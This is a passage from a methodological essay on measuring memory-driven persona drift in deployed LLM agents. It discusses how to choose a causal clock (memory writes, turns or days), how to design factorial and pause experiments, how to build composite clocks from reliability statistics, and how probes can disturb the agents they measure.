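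A plateau in drift is much more useful when logs show how many writes the agent made during it. If the user was on holiday and the agent made no writes for 20 days, the plateau disappears when drift is plotted against writes, as it should if writes cause the drift. If the agent made its usual 4 writes a day over those 20 days, the plateau spans 80 writes and remains a real disagreement with the laboratory.

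### Counting exchange rates instead of fitting them

Even a warp with a single adjustable number can hide an important difference. Suppose writes cause the drift in both settings, but the deployed agent drifts half as fast per write, perhaps because a better model writes its summaries:

D(n) = 1 − exp(−0.005n)

The researcher counts 4 writes a day in the log. With this rate, the curves separate, and after 300 writes drift is 0.777 for the deployed agent and 0.950 for the laboratory agent. The researcher learns that the laboratory agent drifts twice as fast per write.

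Suppose the researcher ignores the log and instead chooses the rate that brings the curves closest together, which is 2 writes a day. The curves then coincide exactly, because the fitted rate absorbs the twofold difference. Testing the rate on later data doesn't reveal the problem, since a rate fitted to the first 25 days predicts the other 50 perfectly.

Researchers should therefore calculate exchange rates from logs rather than fit them to the drift curves. They can record the time of every write and, at each checkpoint, plot the agent's drift against its running total of writes. They should also decide in advance which operations count as writes, since choosing the definition that gives the best match is also a form of fitting the curves.

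The events a clock counts need not occur at a constant rate. In the uneven deployment above, the write clock runs eight times as fast in the first 15 days as in the other 60. This is harmless because the drift did not affect the number of writes.

Hurley (2015), in *A reference relative time-scale as an alternative to chronological age*, applied the same principle to a study of British cotton workers. The scale counts a year as longer when people like the participant are more likely to die in it. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a man who joined at age 25.8 accumulates 0.133 units in 41.2 years, while a woman who joined at 59.6 accumulates 1.355 in 27.9 years. The death rates come from the population of England and Wales, not from the cotton workers, so if the workers die unusually early, their deaths also come early on this scale. Had Hurley derived the scale from the workers' own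 deaths, it would have hidden this difference, as a fitted exchange rate does.

When a log is incomplete, a researcher can estimate a range for the number of writes. If the deployed agent made between 3 and 5 writes a day, it made between 225 and 375 in 75 days. The laboratory curve is at 0.895 after 225 writes and 0.976 after 375. A deployed agent at 0.950 is consistent with the laboratory because it falls between those values, while one at 0.777 falls below both.

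Counting writes in the log stops the researcher from creating a match by adjusting the axis, but it doesn't rule out every false match. When stale facts cause the deployed agent's drift, the log correctly shows 4 writes a day, and the curves still coincide.

### Averaging agents that run at different rates

Researchers often compare a laboratory curve with the average of many deployed agents, but this average can be misleading even on the right clock. Suppose two agents follow the laboratory's law, but one makes 1 write a day and the other makes 7, for an average of 4.

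| Day | Agent with 1 write a day | Agent with 7 writes a day | Average of the two | A single agent with 4 writes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.503 | 0.299 | 0.330 |
| 25 | 0.221 | 0.826 | 0.524 | 0.632 |
| 50 | 0.393 | 0.970 | 0.682 | 0.865 |
| 75 | 0.528 | 0.995 | 0.761 | 0.950 |

By day 75 the two agents have averaged 300 writes and a drift of 0.761, compared with 0.950 in the laboratory after 300 writes. The busy agent's drift has almost levelled off, so its extra writes add too little drift to make up for the quiet agent's fewer writes.

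The average also has the wrong shape. If a researcher describes it as 1 − exp(−ct), the rate c needed to match it falls from about 0.036 on day 10 to 0.019 on day 75. The agents therefore seem to become more stable with age, although neither does.

The researcher can avoid this by plotting each agent's drift against its own writes and then averaging at equal write counts. Both agents' drift then falls exactly on the laboratory curve. But the quiet agent has made only 75 writes by day 75, so beyond 75 writes the average describes only the busy agent.

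Like the loss of facts from summaries, the drift in ARC's physical wellness sessions looks gradual only in the average. The share of drifting turns seems to rise to 38%, but most sessions have only about one assistant turn in each tenth of the session, and that turn either drifts or doesn't. In 33 of the 76 sessions, no turns are labeled as drifting, and in the others drift comes in runs of about three turns.

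A wrong clock most distorts changes that reverse. *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes* (Chabassier, Olivier and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients who each lose weight sharply on a drug and soon regain it, but at different times. The average effect is a long, shallow plateau that resembles none of the patients. In real weight records of people who had started GLP-1 drugs, the ordinary average also hid a rebound. Similarly, if agents in a fleet each drift sharply until a user corrects them, but at different times, the average could suggest a mild, permanent drift. A laboratory agent that drifts and recovers would then seem not to match the fleet.

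Chabassier and colleagues recover the rebound by warping the patients' curves into alignment before averaging them. For agents, the log may record when each user made a correction. If it does, a researcher can plot every agent's drift from its own correction onwards and average those curves without fitting a warp.

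## Experiments that identify the clock

In the false match between memory writes and stale facts, even a perfect log could not reveal the cause, because the deployed agent always made 4 writes a day. To see what such data lack, suppose each write has an effect α and each day an effect β, so that drift after n writes and t days is

D = 1 − exp(−αn − βt)

At 4 writes a day, n = 4t and the exponent becomes −(4α + β)t. The drift curve therefore determines only the sum 4α + β, which is 0.04 here. The write law (α = 0.01, β = 0), the calendar law (α = 0, β = 0.04) and mixtures such as α = 0.005 and β = 0.02 all give the same curve. An agent that makes 8 writes a day provides a second equation, because 8α + β is 0.08 under the write law and 0.04 under the calendar law.

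Small accidental differences in rate can in principle help identify the clock, but they rarely do in practice. Suppose the drift scores of agents on the same schedule have a standard deviation of 0.15. This figure, the two laws and the drift values calculated from them are all invented. Under the write law, the drift scores of agents with 3.8 and 4.2 writes a day differ by only 0.037 on day 25, and detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 260 agents at each rate. With 4 and 8 writes a day, the difference is 0.233, and about eight agents at each rate are enough.

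### Changing the write rate

The simplest test doubles the daily memory writes and changes as little else as possible. For instance, the software could write to memory after every exchange instead of every second one, while the user says the same things on the same days.

| Day | Drift at 8 writes a day, write law | Drift at 8 writes a day, calendar law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.551 | 0.330 |
| 25 | 0.865 | 0.632 |
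| 50 | 0.982 | 0.865 |
| 75 | 0.998 | 0.950 |

The gap is widest, at 0.25, around day 17. By day 75 it is below 0.05, because drift is close to its maximum under either law. A researcher who probes only at the end of the run would miss most of the evidence.

Doubling the number of writes this way also halves the new text that each write covers. If the harm comes from the amount of text rather than from rewriting itself, 200 small writes may do no more damage than 100 larger ones. Drift would then stay near 0.632 even though elapsed time has no effect. A second group could make the original, larger writes twice as often by going through the same conversations in half the time.

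In that second group, the agents make equal numbers of writes at different speeds. In an extreme version, one agent makes 100 writes in 25 days and another makes the same 100 in one day. The write law predicts a drift score of 0.632 for both, while the calendar law predicts 0.632 for the slow agent and 0.039 for the fast one. If the two scores agree, reciprocity holds between those rates. If the fast agent has drifted less, the cause could be elapsed time or unfinished memory jobs, so the experimenter should repeat the fast run with a wait after every session so the jobs can finish.

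### Pausing the agent

During an idle period, only the calendar clock advances. Suppose an agent makes 4 writes a day until day 25, and its operator then pauses it until day 45. During the pause, drift stays at 0.632 under the write law but rises to 0.835 under the calendar law.

The experimenter has to measure drift before the agent resumes work. If the agent goes back to 4 writes a day, it will have made 220 writes by day 75, and most of the difference between the predictions will have gone (0.889 versus 0.950).

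An agent may keep writing while its users are paused. If two of the four daily writes come from a nightly job that runs through the pause, the agent makes 40 more writes, and the write law predicts 0.753 on day 45, roughly halfway between 0.632 and 0.835. Someone who assumed the pause was complete, and didn't check the log for those 40 writes, could easily read this as a mixture of two causes.

A pause can't separate memory writes from user turns or tokens, because all of them stop together. But it is easy to run in a laboratory, where an experimenter can instantly move the simulated date forward by 20 days, as long as the facts in the test environment change to match.

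### Separating turns from tokens

To separate the effects of turns and tokens, an experimenter can send one agent 60 messages of 2,000 tokens and another the same 120,000 tokens as 240 messages of 500. The second agent should drift more if turns cause the drift, since it has had four times as many, but the two should match if tokens cause it. Replies also add tokens, and 240 replies will probably contain more text than 60, so the experimenter has to limit their length. Some memory systems write after every message, which would also quadruple the number of writes, so the test program can instead trigger the same fixed number of writes for both agents.

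The messages must also have the same content. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers ran 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models' internal activity stayed in the range typical of an assistant when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far out of it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models lost an assigned persona faster in dialogues with a task to complete than in dialogues about the persona. If an experiment raised the number of turns by adding emotional conversations, drift caused by the change of subject would be wrongly attributed to the number of turns.

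*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) directly varied the number of interactions by giving persistent agents 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeat exchanges, which are automatic check-ins without a user. More exchanges did not make an agent more likely to stop answering as its assigned persona, but the likelihood did depend on whether the persona was in the agent's system-level instructions.

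This seems to count against interactions as the clock, but the design had little room to show an increase in failures by fifteen exchanges. In the matching condition, without the persona instructions, all 10 sessions had some kind of failure after a single heartbeat exchange, and in 8 of them the agent visibly lost its identity. The result also depended on the outcome measured. One measure stayed flat as exchanges accumulated, while replies that collapsed to a bare token became rarer, occurring in 5, 3, 1 and finally 0 of 10 sessions.

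The kind of exchange mattered more than the number of exchanges. None of 20 sessions showed the loss of identity when the agents resumed without the persona instructions after a persona-rich conversation with a human. A tally of interactions misses this difference because it counts a heartbeat and a human message equally.

### Disabling memory writes

Another way to separate interactions from writes is to give two agents the same conversations but let only one of them save anything. On day 25, the agent with normal memory should have drifted by 0.632 under both laws. The agent that cannot write should have drifted by 0 under the write law and by 0.632 under the calendar law.

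Removing the memory tool would reduce the number of writes, but it would also change the agent's instructions and leave fewer tool results in its context. A better control is a sham write, in which the agent calls the tool and receives the usual confirmation but the program saves nothing. A similar control mattered when Ding and colleagues tested their short reminder on four output formats it had not demonstrated. The reminder improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but so did a placebo with the same structure and unrelated content.

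Disabling writes also stops an agent from correcting its memory. The agent with normal memory can record a customer's new address, while the agent that cannot write keeps using the old one. If stale facts cause the drift, the agent that cannot write could end up worse. Comparing no writes with 100 also shows only whether writes matter at all. A single biased note might cause all the drift, in which case the total number of writes would still be the wrong axis. Testing intermediate levels, such as 25 and 50 writes, would reveal that.

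### When frequency changes together with something else

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reminders keep a model in character. The model played a student with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) in 28-turn conversations. After every four turns, four judge models filled in an 18-item symptom questionnaire about the latest segment, scored from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the student's symptoms faded from the conversation. This drift occurred within a session, not over months, but the study illustrates how hard it is to isolate a frequency.

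In the main experiment, some conversations received three reminders, after the second, fourth and sixth checkpoints. In a follow-up, others received five, one after every checkpoint from the second to the sixth. When the reminder was short, the score fell by 2.40 points per checkpoint with five reminders and by 2.66 with three. When the reminder was the full persona description, the score fell by 2.12 points per checkpoint with five reminders and by 2.19 with three.

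Drift was slightly lower with more reminders, but Leins and colleagues write that these comparisons "do not isolate frequency". They generated the two schedules in separate runs. The extra reminders also came at particular points in the conversation, so their position could matter as much as their number. A comparison within the main experiment has a similar flaw. In the short-reminder condition, scores fell by an average of 4.77 points over intervals without a reminder and 0.55 points over intervals with one. But the intervals without a reminder include the first, when scores were already falling and no reminder was yet possible.

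In other conversations, a program sent a reminder only when the score had moved far enough from its starting value, so the number of reminders depended on the drift.

| What the program sent when it detected drift | Median number of interventions | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | 5 | −15.2 |
| Full persona description | 4 | −12.9 |
| Instruction about the specific behaviour that had changed | 3 | −6.9 |

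The groups with more interventions in the table drifted further, but this doesn't show that interventions cause drift, because conversations that drifted more triggered more interventions. Leins and colleagues warn against treating the low intervention count for specific instructions as an advantage in itself, and they advise future experiments to match the number of interventions across schedules. Counts of user corrections in deployment have the same problem, because users correct an agent when it has already gone wrong.

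An experiment can also change the frequency and content of messages together. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, compared periodic grounding messages with a safety persona introduced once, using nine simulated users and 27 conversations. A difference between the two policies could come from the repetition of the messages or from their content. Isolating the effect of repetition would require sending the same text once in some conversations and several times in others.

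ANCHOR, a 2026 test of AI companions by Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, used nine interaction schedules. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covers 2,008 conversations, 27 personas and three memory configurations. The schedules would identify a clock only if the same conversations, with the same number of memory writes, took place at different speeds. The results cited in *RealCompanion* do not isolate a schedule effect. Trajectory accuracy was 44.4%, and recall of the user's state was near chance under every memory configuration, but neither figure is broken down by schedule. Because recall was already near chance, it also could not have fallen much further under any schedule.

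### A design with eight schedules

A *factorial design* runs every combination of the levels of several factors, so each factor changes while the others stay balanced. The example below gives writes, user turns and days two levels each. It adds an invented turn law, 1 − exp(−0.01m) for m user turns. All eight schedules use the same total number of tokens and the same source text, divided into longer or shorter messages.

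| Writes | User turns | Days | Drift if writes cause it | Drift if turns cause it | Drift if elapsed time causes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 100 | 25 | 0.865 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 100 | 200 | 25 | 0.632 | 0.865 | 0.632 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 200 | 25 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 0.865 | 0.632 | 0.865 |
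| 100 | 200 | 50 | 0.632 | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 200 | 50 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.865 |

To estimate the effect of writes, the researcher subtracts the average drift of the four schedules with 100 writes from that of the four with 200. The difference is 0.233 if writes are the only cause of drift, and zero if turns or days are the only cause. The researcher estimates the effects of turns and days the same way. If all three effects are zero but the agents have drifted, the cause is something the design kept constant, such as the number of tokens.

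The test program should trigger the writes so that drift cannot change how many there are. It should also spread them evenly over each schedule, because otherwise their timing would become a fourth factor.

Experiments on this pattern are feasible at a large scale. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, by Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, reports a full factorial experiment with 84,540 simulated episodes and models from eight families. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent could wait for a reward or take it at once, which ended the episode. The factors were whether others could see the choice, what stress the agent's persona was under, and how the agent deliberated. None of these factors changes only the rate of a clock. More deliberation would add tokens to each step, but it would also change how the agent decides.

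Their statistical method applies more directly to drift. They used survival analysis, treating the step at which an agent first takes the reward as its time of failure. In a drift study, failure would mean crossing a set level of drift, and agents that never cross it would stay in the analysis as having survived to the end of the run.

A laboratory experiment identifies the clock only in the laboratory. In the false match, writes cause the laboratory agent's drift, so the eight schedules would correctly identify writes as the clock there. A researcher who then used the write axis for both settings would trust the false match more. To identify the clock in deployment, researchers have to change a rate there too, for instance by setting the memory of a random half of the agents to update twice as often.

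### How many agents, and what to decide in advance

With five agents on each schedule, the design needs 40 agents. Each effect compares 20 agents with 20 others, so its standard error is

0.15 · √(2/20) ≈ 0.047

The predicted effect of 0.233 is nearly five times as large. Three separate experiments with the same precision would need 120 agents, because each agent would be used in only one comparison.

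It takes more agents to show that a clock has no effect. The 95% confidence interval here extends about 0.09 on either side of the estimate, so a result of zero would still be compatible with a modest effect. Narrowing it to 0.05 on either side takes about 140 agents. Leins and colleagues were careful not to treat the lack of a significant difference at the first checkpoint as proof that their groups started out equal.

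The agents must be independent, with their own conversations and random seeds. Repeated checkpoints on one agent are not replications. Leins and colleagues collected 8,400 checkpoint scores from 1,200 conversations and used a statistical model with a separate starting level and rate of change for each conversation, so that the seven scores from one conversation were not treated as independent results.

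The researcher should hold out one write rate until the end of the analysis. Suppose the researcher fits the drift law to agents that make 4 writes a day (the deployment rate) and 100 writes a day (the laboratory rate), then tests it on agents that make 20. These agents reach 100 writes on day 5, when the write law predicts a score of 0.632 and the calendar law predicts 0.181. A score of 0.45 would contradict both laws and might mean that the effect of a write depends on the pace of writing. More data at the original two rates could not provide this check, because a law with enough adjustable parameters can fit both rates and still be wrong at the rates between them.

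The researcher should also write down the clock, including what counts as a write, before seeing the results. Suppose there are ten possible definitions, all wrong, and each has an independent 5% chance of making the curves agree. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The same written plan should fix the probes, the checkpoints and how close two curves have to be to count as a match. If people or models score the answers, the agent's schedule should be hidden from them. Liu and colleagues removed the intervention messages from each conversation before judge models scored it. A drift study would also need to remove timestamps.

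### Probes that move the clock

A probe is itself an interaction, so it adds a user turn, at least one agent step and some tokens. If the memory system saves the exchange, the probe also adds a memory write.

Suppose a researcher gives both agents from the false match ten probes a day, and the memory system makes one write per probe. This time writes cause the drift in both agents, but the log counts only writes from ordinary use. The deployed agent reaches its hundredth ordinary write on day 25, after 250 probe writes, so its drift is 0.970. The laboratory agent reaches its hundredth on day 1, after 10 probe writes, so its drift is 0.667. The two curves are far apart because the deployed agent went through 24 more days of testing.

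Counting the probe writes would correct the time axis, but the researchers' probes would still cause most of the deployed agent's drift, so its curve would no longer describe normal use. The problem is worse in an idle period, because saving a probe ends that period.

Fork-and-probe measurement puts the questions to a disposable copy of the agent, so they don't affect the original as long as its memory is copied too. Where copying is impossible, a researcher can assign different agents to different checkpoints and probe each agent only once. Leins and colleagues had judges rate their simulated student's ordinary conversation instead of asking it probe questions. This avoids disturbing the agent, but without a fixed question, a change of subject can change the score. The researchers also inserted each reminder for a single reply and then removed it from the context. A probe could work in the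 same way, as long as it is kept out of the memory system.

With any method, researchers can check whether the probes themselves change the agents. One group answers probes at every checkpoint, and a second group on the same schedule answers them only on the last day. If the two groups differ on that day, the earlier probes changed the agents.

### When nobody can randomise deployment

Operators may refuse to change how often a customer's agent saves its memory, and no one can dictate how often people talk to an AI companion. But natural differences in use can be large. Behnam and colleagues released ten people's complete conversations with an AI companion, which ranged from 115 to 12,627 messages per person. Three of the ten happen to form a useful comparison.

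| User | Days from first to last message | Days with messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| U02 | 101 | 19 | 173 |
| U03 | 46 | 12 | 173 |
| U05 | 46 | 23 | 420 |

If messages cause a companion's drift, the companions of U02 and U03 should have drifted equally far, and U05's should have drifted further. If elapsed time causes it, the companions of U03 and U05 should have drifted equally far, and U02's should have drifted further. This comparison is only an illustration, because Behnam and colleagues studied how well AI systems understand these people, not how the companions drifted. Three people would also be far too few to test either explanation. People who write more may discuss different subjects, and some may stop writing because their companion has changed, so the long records would come mostly from people whose companions stayed stable.

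Comparing users with their own earlier habits removes the stable differences between people. In *MemUse* (2026), a four-month study of a deployed chatbot, the average number of sessions per user fell from 13.4 in November to 10.3 in February, while the words per session rose from 152 to 245. February was therefore 23% shorter than November when measured in sessions, but about 24% longer when measured in words, estimated by multiplying the averages. If an agent's drift also slowed by about a quarter, that would favour sessions as the time axis, but drift that levels off with age would slow down too. Including users who start in different months helps separate these two explanations, because their habits then change at different ages of the agent.

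*MemUse* also randomised memory conditions in a deployed study, switching users between them at random from session to session, with an average of 6.3 sessions per condition for each user. This design suits effects that end with the session. Lasting drift would carry over from one condition to the next, so a test of write rates would have to keep each user on one rate for the whole study.

An outside event can change one clock for all users at once. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports on research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who treated two provider updates as natural experiments and classified 54,861 Reddit posts. In the 30 days after an update to the companion app Replika, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. After the release of GPT-5, it rose from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users. The posts measure people's reactions, not the chatbots' behaviour,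 and Reddit users are not typical. But the method would work for drift logs. If drift jumped on the date of an update in both heavy and light users, that would suggest that drift follows calendar time. A service outage could similarly provide an idle period that users did not choose.

An operator who can't set the rate of use can still email a random half of users to encourage them to use the agent more. Suppose the email raises their write rate from 4 to 5 a day. On day 25, the write law predicts drift of 0.713 for the emailed group and 0.632 for the rest, while the calendar law predicts 0.632 for both. Detecting such a small difference would take about 55 agents in each group, or more if only some users respond to the email. A difference would favour writes over elapsed time, but not over turns or tokens, because the email raises those too.

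If even that is impossible, the researcher can replay real schedules in the laboratory. One copy of the agent would receive a fixed set of 173 messages with the timing of U02, and another would receive the same messages with the timing of U03, so only the pace would differ. This would show how the laboratory agent responds to realistic rates, but applying the result to the deployed agent would still require assuming that both drift for the same reason.

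## Agents with several drift mechanisms at once

An agent's memory can lose details each time a model rewrites it, and the facts that survive go out of date as days pass. Both processes cause drift, so neither the number of memory writes nor the number of days is a causal clock on its own. Compressing time also changes how much each process contributes to the drift.

In an invented example, an agent's drift after n memory writes and t days is

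D = 1 − exp(−(0.006n + 0.016t))

A deployed agent makes 4 writes a day for 75 days, or 300 in total. Writes add 1.8 to the sum in the exponent and elapsed time adds 1.2, so drift is 1 − exp(−3.0) = 0.950. A laboratory agent makes its 300 writes in 3 days. Writes again add 1.8, but elapsed time adds only 0.048, so drift is about 0.842.

The laboratory could continue the run until the score reaches 0.950, which takes about 487 writes, or 4.87 days at 100 writes a day. The final score then matches the one in deployment, but writes account for 97% of the exponent in the laboratory and 60% in deployment.

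| Writes per day (invented) | Days to reach 300 writes | Drift after 300 writes | Share of the exponent from writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.999 | 27% |
| 4 | 75 | 0.950 | 60% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.870 | 88% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.842 | 97% |

The rows with 1 and 4 writes a day could describe two customers of the same company, so the mixture of drift mechanisms can also differ between deployed agents.

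The mixture of mechanisms matters most when researchers use the laboratory to test a remedy. Suppose an operator refreshes every stored fact daily, which removes the effect of elapsed time. Drift at the end of the run falls from 0.950 to 0.835 in deployment but only from 0.950 to 0.946 in the laboratory run of 487 writes, so researchers would wrongly dismiss the remedy. They would overestimate the benefit of a summarising model that halves the harm per write, because it lowers drift to 0.785 in the laboratory but only to 0.878 in deployment.

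### A clock that counts both writes and days

Taking the factor 0.006 out of the exponent gives

D = 1 − exp(−0.006(n + 2.67t))

where 2.67 is 0.016/0.006. The quantity n + 2.67t is a *composite clock*, a single axis built as a weighted combination of several counts. On this clock, a day counts as much as 2.67 writes. The deployed agent ends at 300 + 200 = 500, and the laboratory agent reaches 500 after its 487 writes. After 300 writes, the laboratory agent is only at 308, a reading that the deployed agent passed on day 46, when its drift was also 0.842.

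The clock works because the effects of the two causes add in the exponent. If rewriting did more harm to a memory full of stale facts, the exponent would also contain a term such as n·t, and no weighted sum of writes and days would align the runs at every rate of writes per day.

Even when the clock works, it aligns only the total drift, not each mechanism's share of it. When the clock reads 500, elapsed time still accounts for 40% of the exponent in deployment and 3% in the laboratory, so the laboratory test of the daily refresh would be just as misleading.

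### Estimating the weights

In practice nobody knows the weight w in n + wt, but researchers can estimate it from agents that reach a set level of drift after different combinations of writes and days. Oakes used *maximum likelihood* to estimate such weights in collapsible models, in which survival depends only on the current totals. Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed data most probable.

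Duchesne describes the procedure. The researcher picks a value of w, converts every agent's history to clock readings, and finds the best-fitting survival curve G from some standard family. After repeating this for many values of w, the researcher keeps the one with the highest likelihood. An agent that never reaches the set level contributes G(c), its probability of surviving to its final reading c. An agent that does reach it contributes

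−G′(c) · (clock units per day at that moment)

If the 4 writes a day are treated as a steady flow, the factor in brackets is 4 + w. Leaving it out would favour slow clocks, because the crossings are closer together on a slow clock, which raises their density.

Kordonsky and Gertsbakh look for the weights that give the lifetimes the smallest *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Their method doesn't require choosing a family of survival curves. The table applies the method to three agents that follow the invented law exactly and shows their readings when drift reaches 0.950.

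| Clock | Agent with 1 write a day | Agent with 4 writes a day | Agent with 100 writes a day | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes alone | 136 | 300 | 487 | 0.47 |
| n + t | 273 | 375 | 492 | 0.24 |
| n + 2.67t | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| n + 5t | 818 | 675 | 511 | 0.19 |
| Days alone | 136 | 75 | 5 | 0.75 |

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean keeps the choice of units from affecting the result. The standard deviation is smaller for days (54) than for writes (143), but days vary more relative to their mean.

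Heavily and lightly used agents cross the threshold at the same average reading on the right clock, but at different averages on a wrong one, which adds to the spread. Duchesne proves that the method finds the right weight in large samples for a class of models that includes this one, when each unit is used at its own constant rate. But he sees no obvious general link between a small relative spread and an ideal time scale. If c is an ideal scale, so is c², yet the two have different relative spreads.

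The method can also be imprecise. In one of Duchesne's simulations, with a nonlinear clock and widely scattered lifetimes, it was 23.5% as efficient as maximum likelihood, so it would need about four times as many units for the same precision. A rank-based method reached 84.2% and can also handle units that have not yet failed.

Kordonsky and Gertsbakh applied their method to the 30 steel specimens that Duchesne later reanalysed. They estimated that one high-stress cycle does as much damage as 6.77 low-stress cycles. Duchesne gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.99 to 8.77, and four other methods gave estimates between 6.59 and 6.97. Thirty specimens were enough because their loading programmes varied widely, from 0.05 to 18 high-stress cycles for every low-stress one. In simulations where usage varied little, samples of about 100 were far too small.

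A laboratory that runs only at high speed has the same difficulty. In the invented example, after 300 writes, drift reaches 0.850 in agents that make 50 writes a day and 0.842 in agents that make 100. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier examples, detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 6,500 agents at each rate. Some laboratory agents therefore have to run slowly, at least in simulated time.

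Researchers can estimate the weight from deployed agents with different write rates and apply it unchanged to the laboratory. As with exchange rates, they shouldn't choose the weight that makes the laboratory and deployment curves agree, because that can hide a real difference in the harm per write.

### When no fixed weights work

A composite clock fails if agents with equal totals can drift by different amounts. Suppose a nightly consolidation keeps at most five of the day's new entries and deletes the rest, and these deletions cause the drift. The table compares two hypothetical agents.

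| Agent | New entries | Days | Total entries | Consolidations | Entries deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 every day | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Bursty | 40 on the first day, then none | 10 | 40 | 10 | 35 |

No weights can put these two agents on one curve, because their histories contain the same events in a different order. The steady agent consolidates its memory after every four entries, while the bursty agent consolidates once after forty entries and nine other times with nothing to sort.

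Time compression makes a steady agent resemble the bursty one. A deployed agent with 4 entries a day for 75 days keeps all 300, while a laboratory agent with 100 entries a day for 3 days keeps only 15 of its 300. Compression therefore exaggerates drift from lost entries, although it hides drift from stale facts.

Laboratory data may not reveal the problem. As long as every day brings at least five entries, the number deleted after n entries and t days is exactly

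n − 5t

A researcher who tests agents with 20, 50 and 100 entries a day would find this clock fits perfectly. But it gives 300 − 375 = −75 deletions for the deployed agent, which is impossible. The clock would also run backwards on any day with no entries. Kordonsky and Gertsbakh require positive weights, which would rule out this clock.

One solution is to measure time by the number of deletions in the memory log. Another is to consolidate memory after each simulated day, so that the laboratory agent loses nothing either.

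A precise estimate does not prove that fixed weights work. Duchesne estimated how many weaker cycles a stronger one was worth for aluminium specimens on which every scale he tried had failed. He got about 11.5 when he divided the cycles one way and 24.2 when he divided them another. In *On a Class of Simple Lifetime Regression Models, Multiple Time Scales*, he calls collapsibility a relatively strong assumption and notes that there is no test that would detect every kind of violation. Researchers therefore have to test for the violations they consider likely, for instance by comparing steady and bursty schedules with equal totals.

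### What AgingBench compresses

AgingBench, the memory test by Zhu and colleagues, compresses some causes of drift but not others. They describe its 50-session build as having "the competing content of 200 sessions written within 50". The 50-session and 200-session builds both plant 12 facts in each history and give each fact 12 rivals.

| Total by the last session | 50-session build | 200-session build | Ratio |
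|---|---|---|---|
| Rival values for the planted facts | 144 | 144 | 1.0 |
| Versions of each changing attribute | 24 | 40 | 1.7 |
| Tokens | about 122,000 | about 444,000 | 3.6 |
| Rewrites of a Summarize memory | 50 | 200 | 4.0 |

These consequences are inferences from the design of the builds, and Zhu and colleagues do not report them. With 144 rivals in both builds, Naive RAG's accuracy on the planted facts should fall by roughly the same amount in each, unless the extra ordinary conversation in the longer build also crowds the retrieval results.

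Summarize rewrites its memory once per session, so each fact goes through about a quarter as many rewrites in the 50-session build. With gpt-6-luna, Summarize had lost 56% of the planted facts by session 50. If each rewrite had the same independent chance of dropping a fact, about 4% of the facts (0.44⁴) would remain after four times as many rewrites.

That figure is only an illustration, because the word limit differs too. Summarize can use up to 2% of the history's word count, capped at 4,000 words. The limit is roughly 1,800 words at session 50 and reaches the cap at about session 120 in the longer build (both estimates use the average session length). Even with the rivals matched, the longer build gives Summarize more room for the same 12 facts but also more rewrites and more conversation to summarise, so the net effect is hard to predict.

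The builds also differ in their number of revisions. Under the rough model in which a search returns 10 versions at random, Naive RAG would find the current version 42% of the time with 24 versions and 25% of the time with 40. If its answers about changing attributes were worse in the longer build, the extra versions could explain that even if pace had no effect.

Researchers can change these numbers in the generator to make a cleaner comparison. They could give both builds 24 versions and run Naive RAG and Summarize on each. Another setting keeps the number of rivals per session constant, which would give a 50-session history 36 rivals instead of 144. Comparing Summarize on the two 50-session histories would show how much the number of rivals matters when the number of rewrites stays the same.

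### Combining the causes, separating them or claiming less

A composite clock is useful for forecasting total drift. In the invented deployment, drift reaches 0.950 when the clock reads 500, which happens on day 75 at 4 writes a day. But the forecast needs an estimate of future use. If the user switches to 8 writes a day after day 30, the clock reaches 500 on day 58 instead. For scales that combine time and mileage, Syamsundar, Naikan and Wu (2020), in *Alternative scales in reliability models for a repairable system*, assume that the most recent usage rate will continue.

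Syamsundar and colleagues also distinguish a machine's total use from its use since its last failure. An agent whose operator rebuilds its memory after a failure may need the same distinction, because writes to the old memory may no longer matter.

Researchers can also keep a separate clock for each mechanism. In reliability research, Singpurwalla and Wilson (1998), in *Failure models indexed by two scales*, keep time and usage as two scales and link them with an additive hazards model, in which usage adds to the risk of failure. For an agent, one set of probes could test for details lost in rewriting and another for stale facts. Suppose the two scores follow the two parts of the invented law:

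| Probes | Drift law | Laboratory after 300 writes in 3 days | Deployment after 300 writes in 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost details | 1 − exp(−0.006n) | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| Stale facts | 1 − exp(−0.016t) | 0.047 | 0.699 |

On the write axis, the curves for lost details agree over the whole deployment. On the day axis, the curves for stale facts agree as well, but only for the first 3 of 75 days. This shows exactly which part of the deployment the laboratory hasn't tested. Researchers could fill the gap with a separate experiment that advances the simulated date by 75 days, and then combine the two results:

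1 − (1 − 0.835)(1 − 0.699) = 0.950

The calculation assumes that the mechanisms don't affect each other, which wasn't true of AgingBench's Consolidating memory. Rewriting lost some attributes, which could then no longer produce outdated answers, and this hid some of the staleness. Separate clocks require more probes, and a single wrong answer can have several causes. Still, researchers who log the counts and scores separately can calculate a composite clock later, whereas a single drift score plotted on a composite clock doesn't show what each mechanism contributed.

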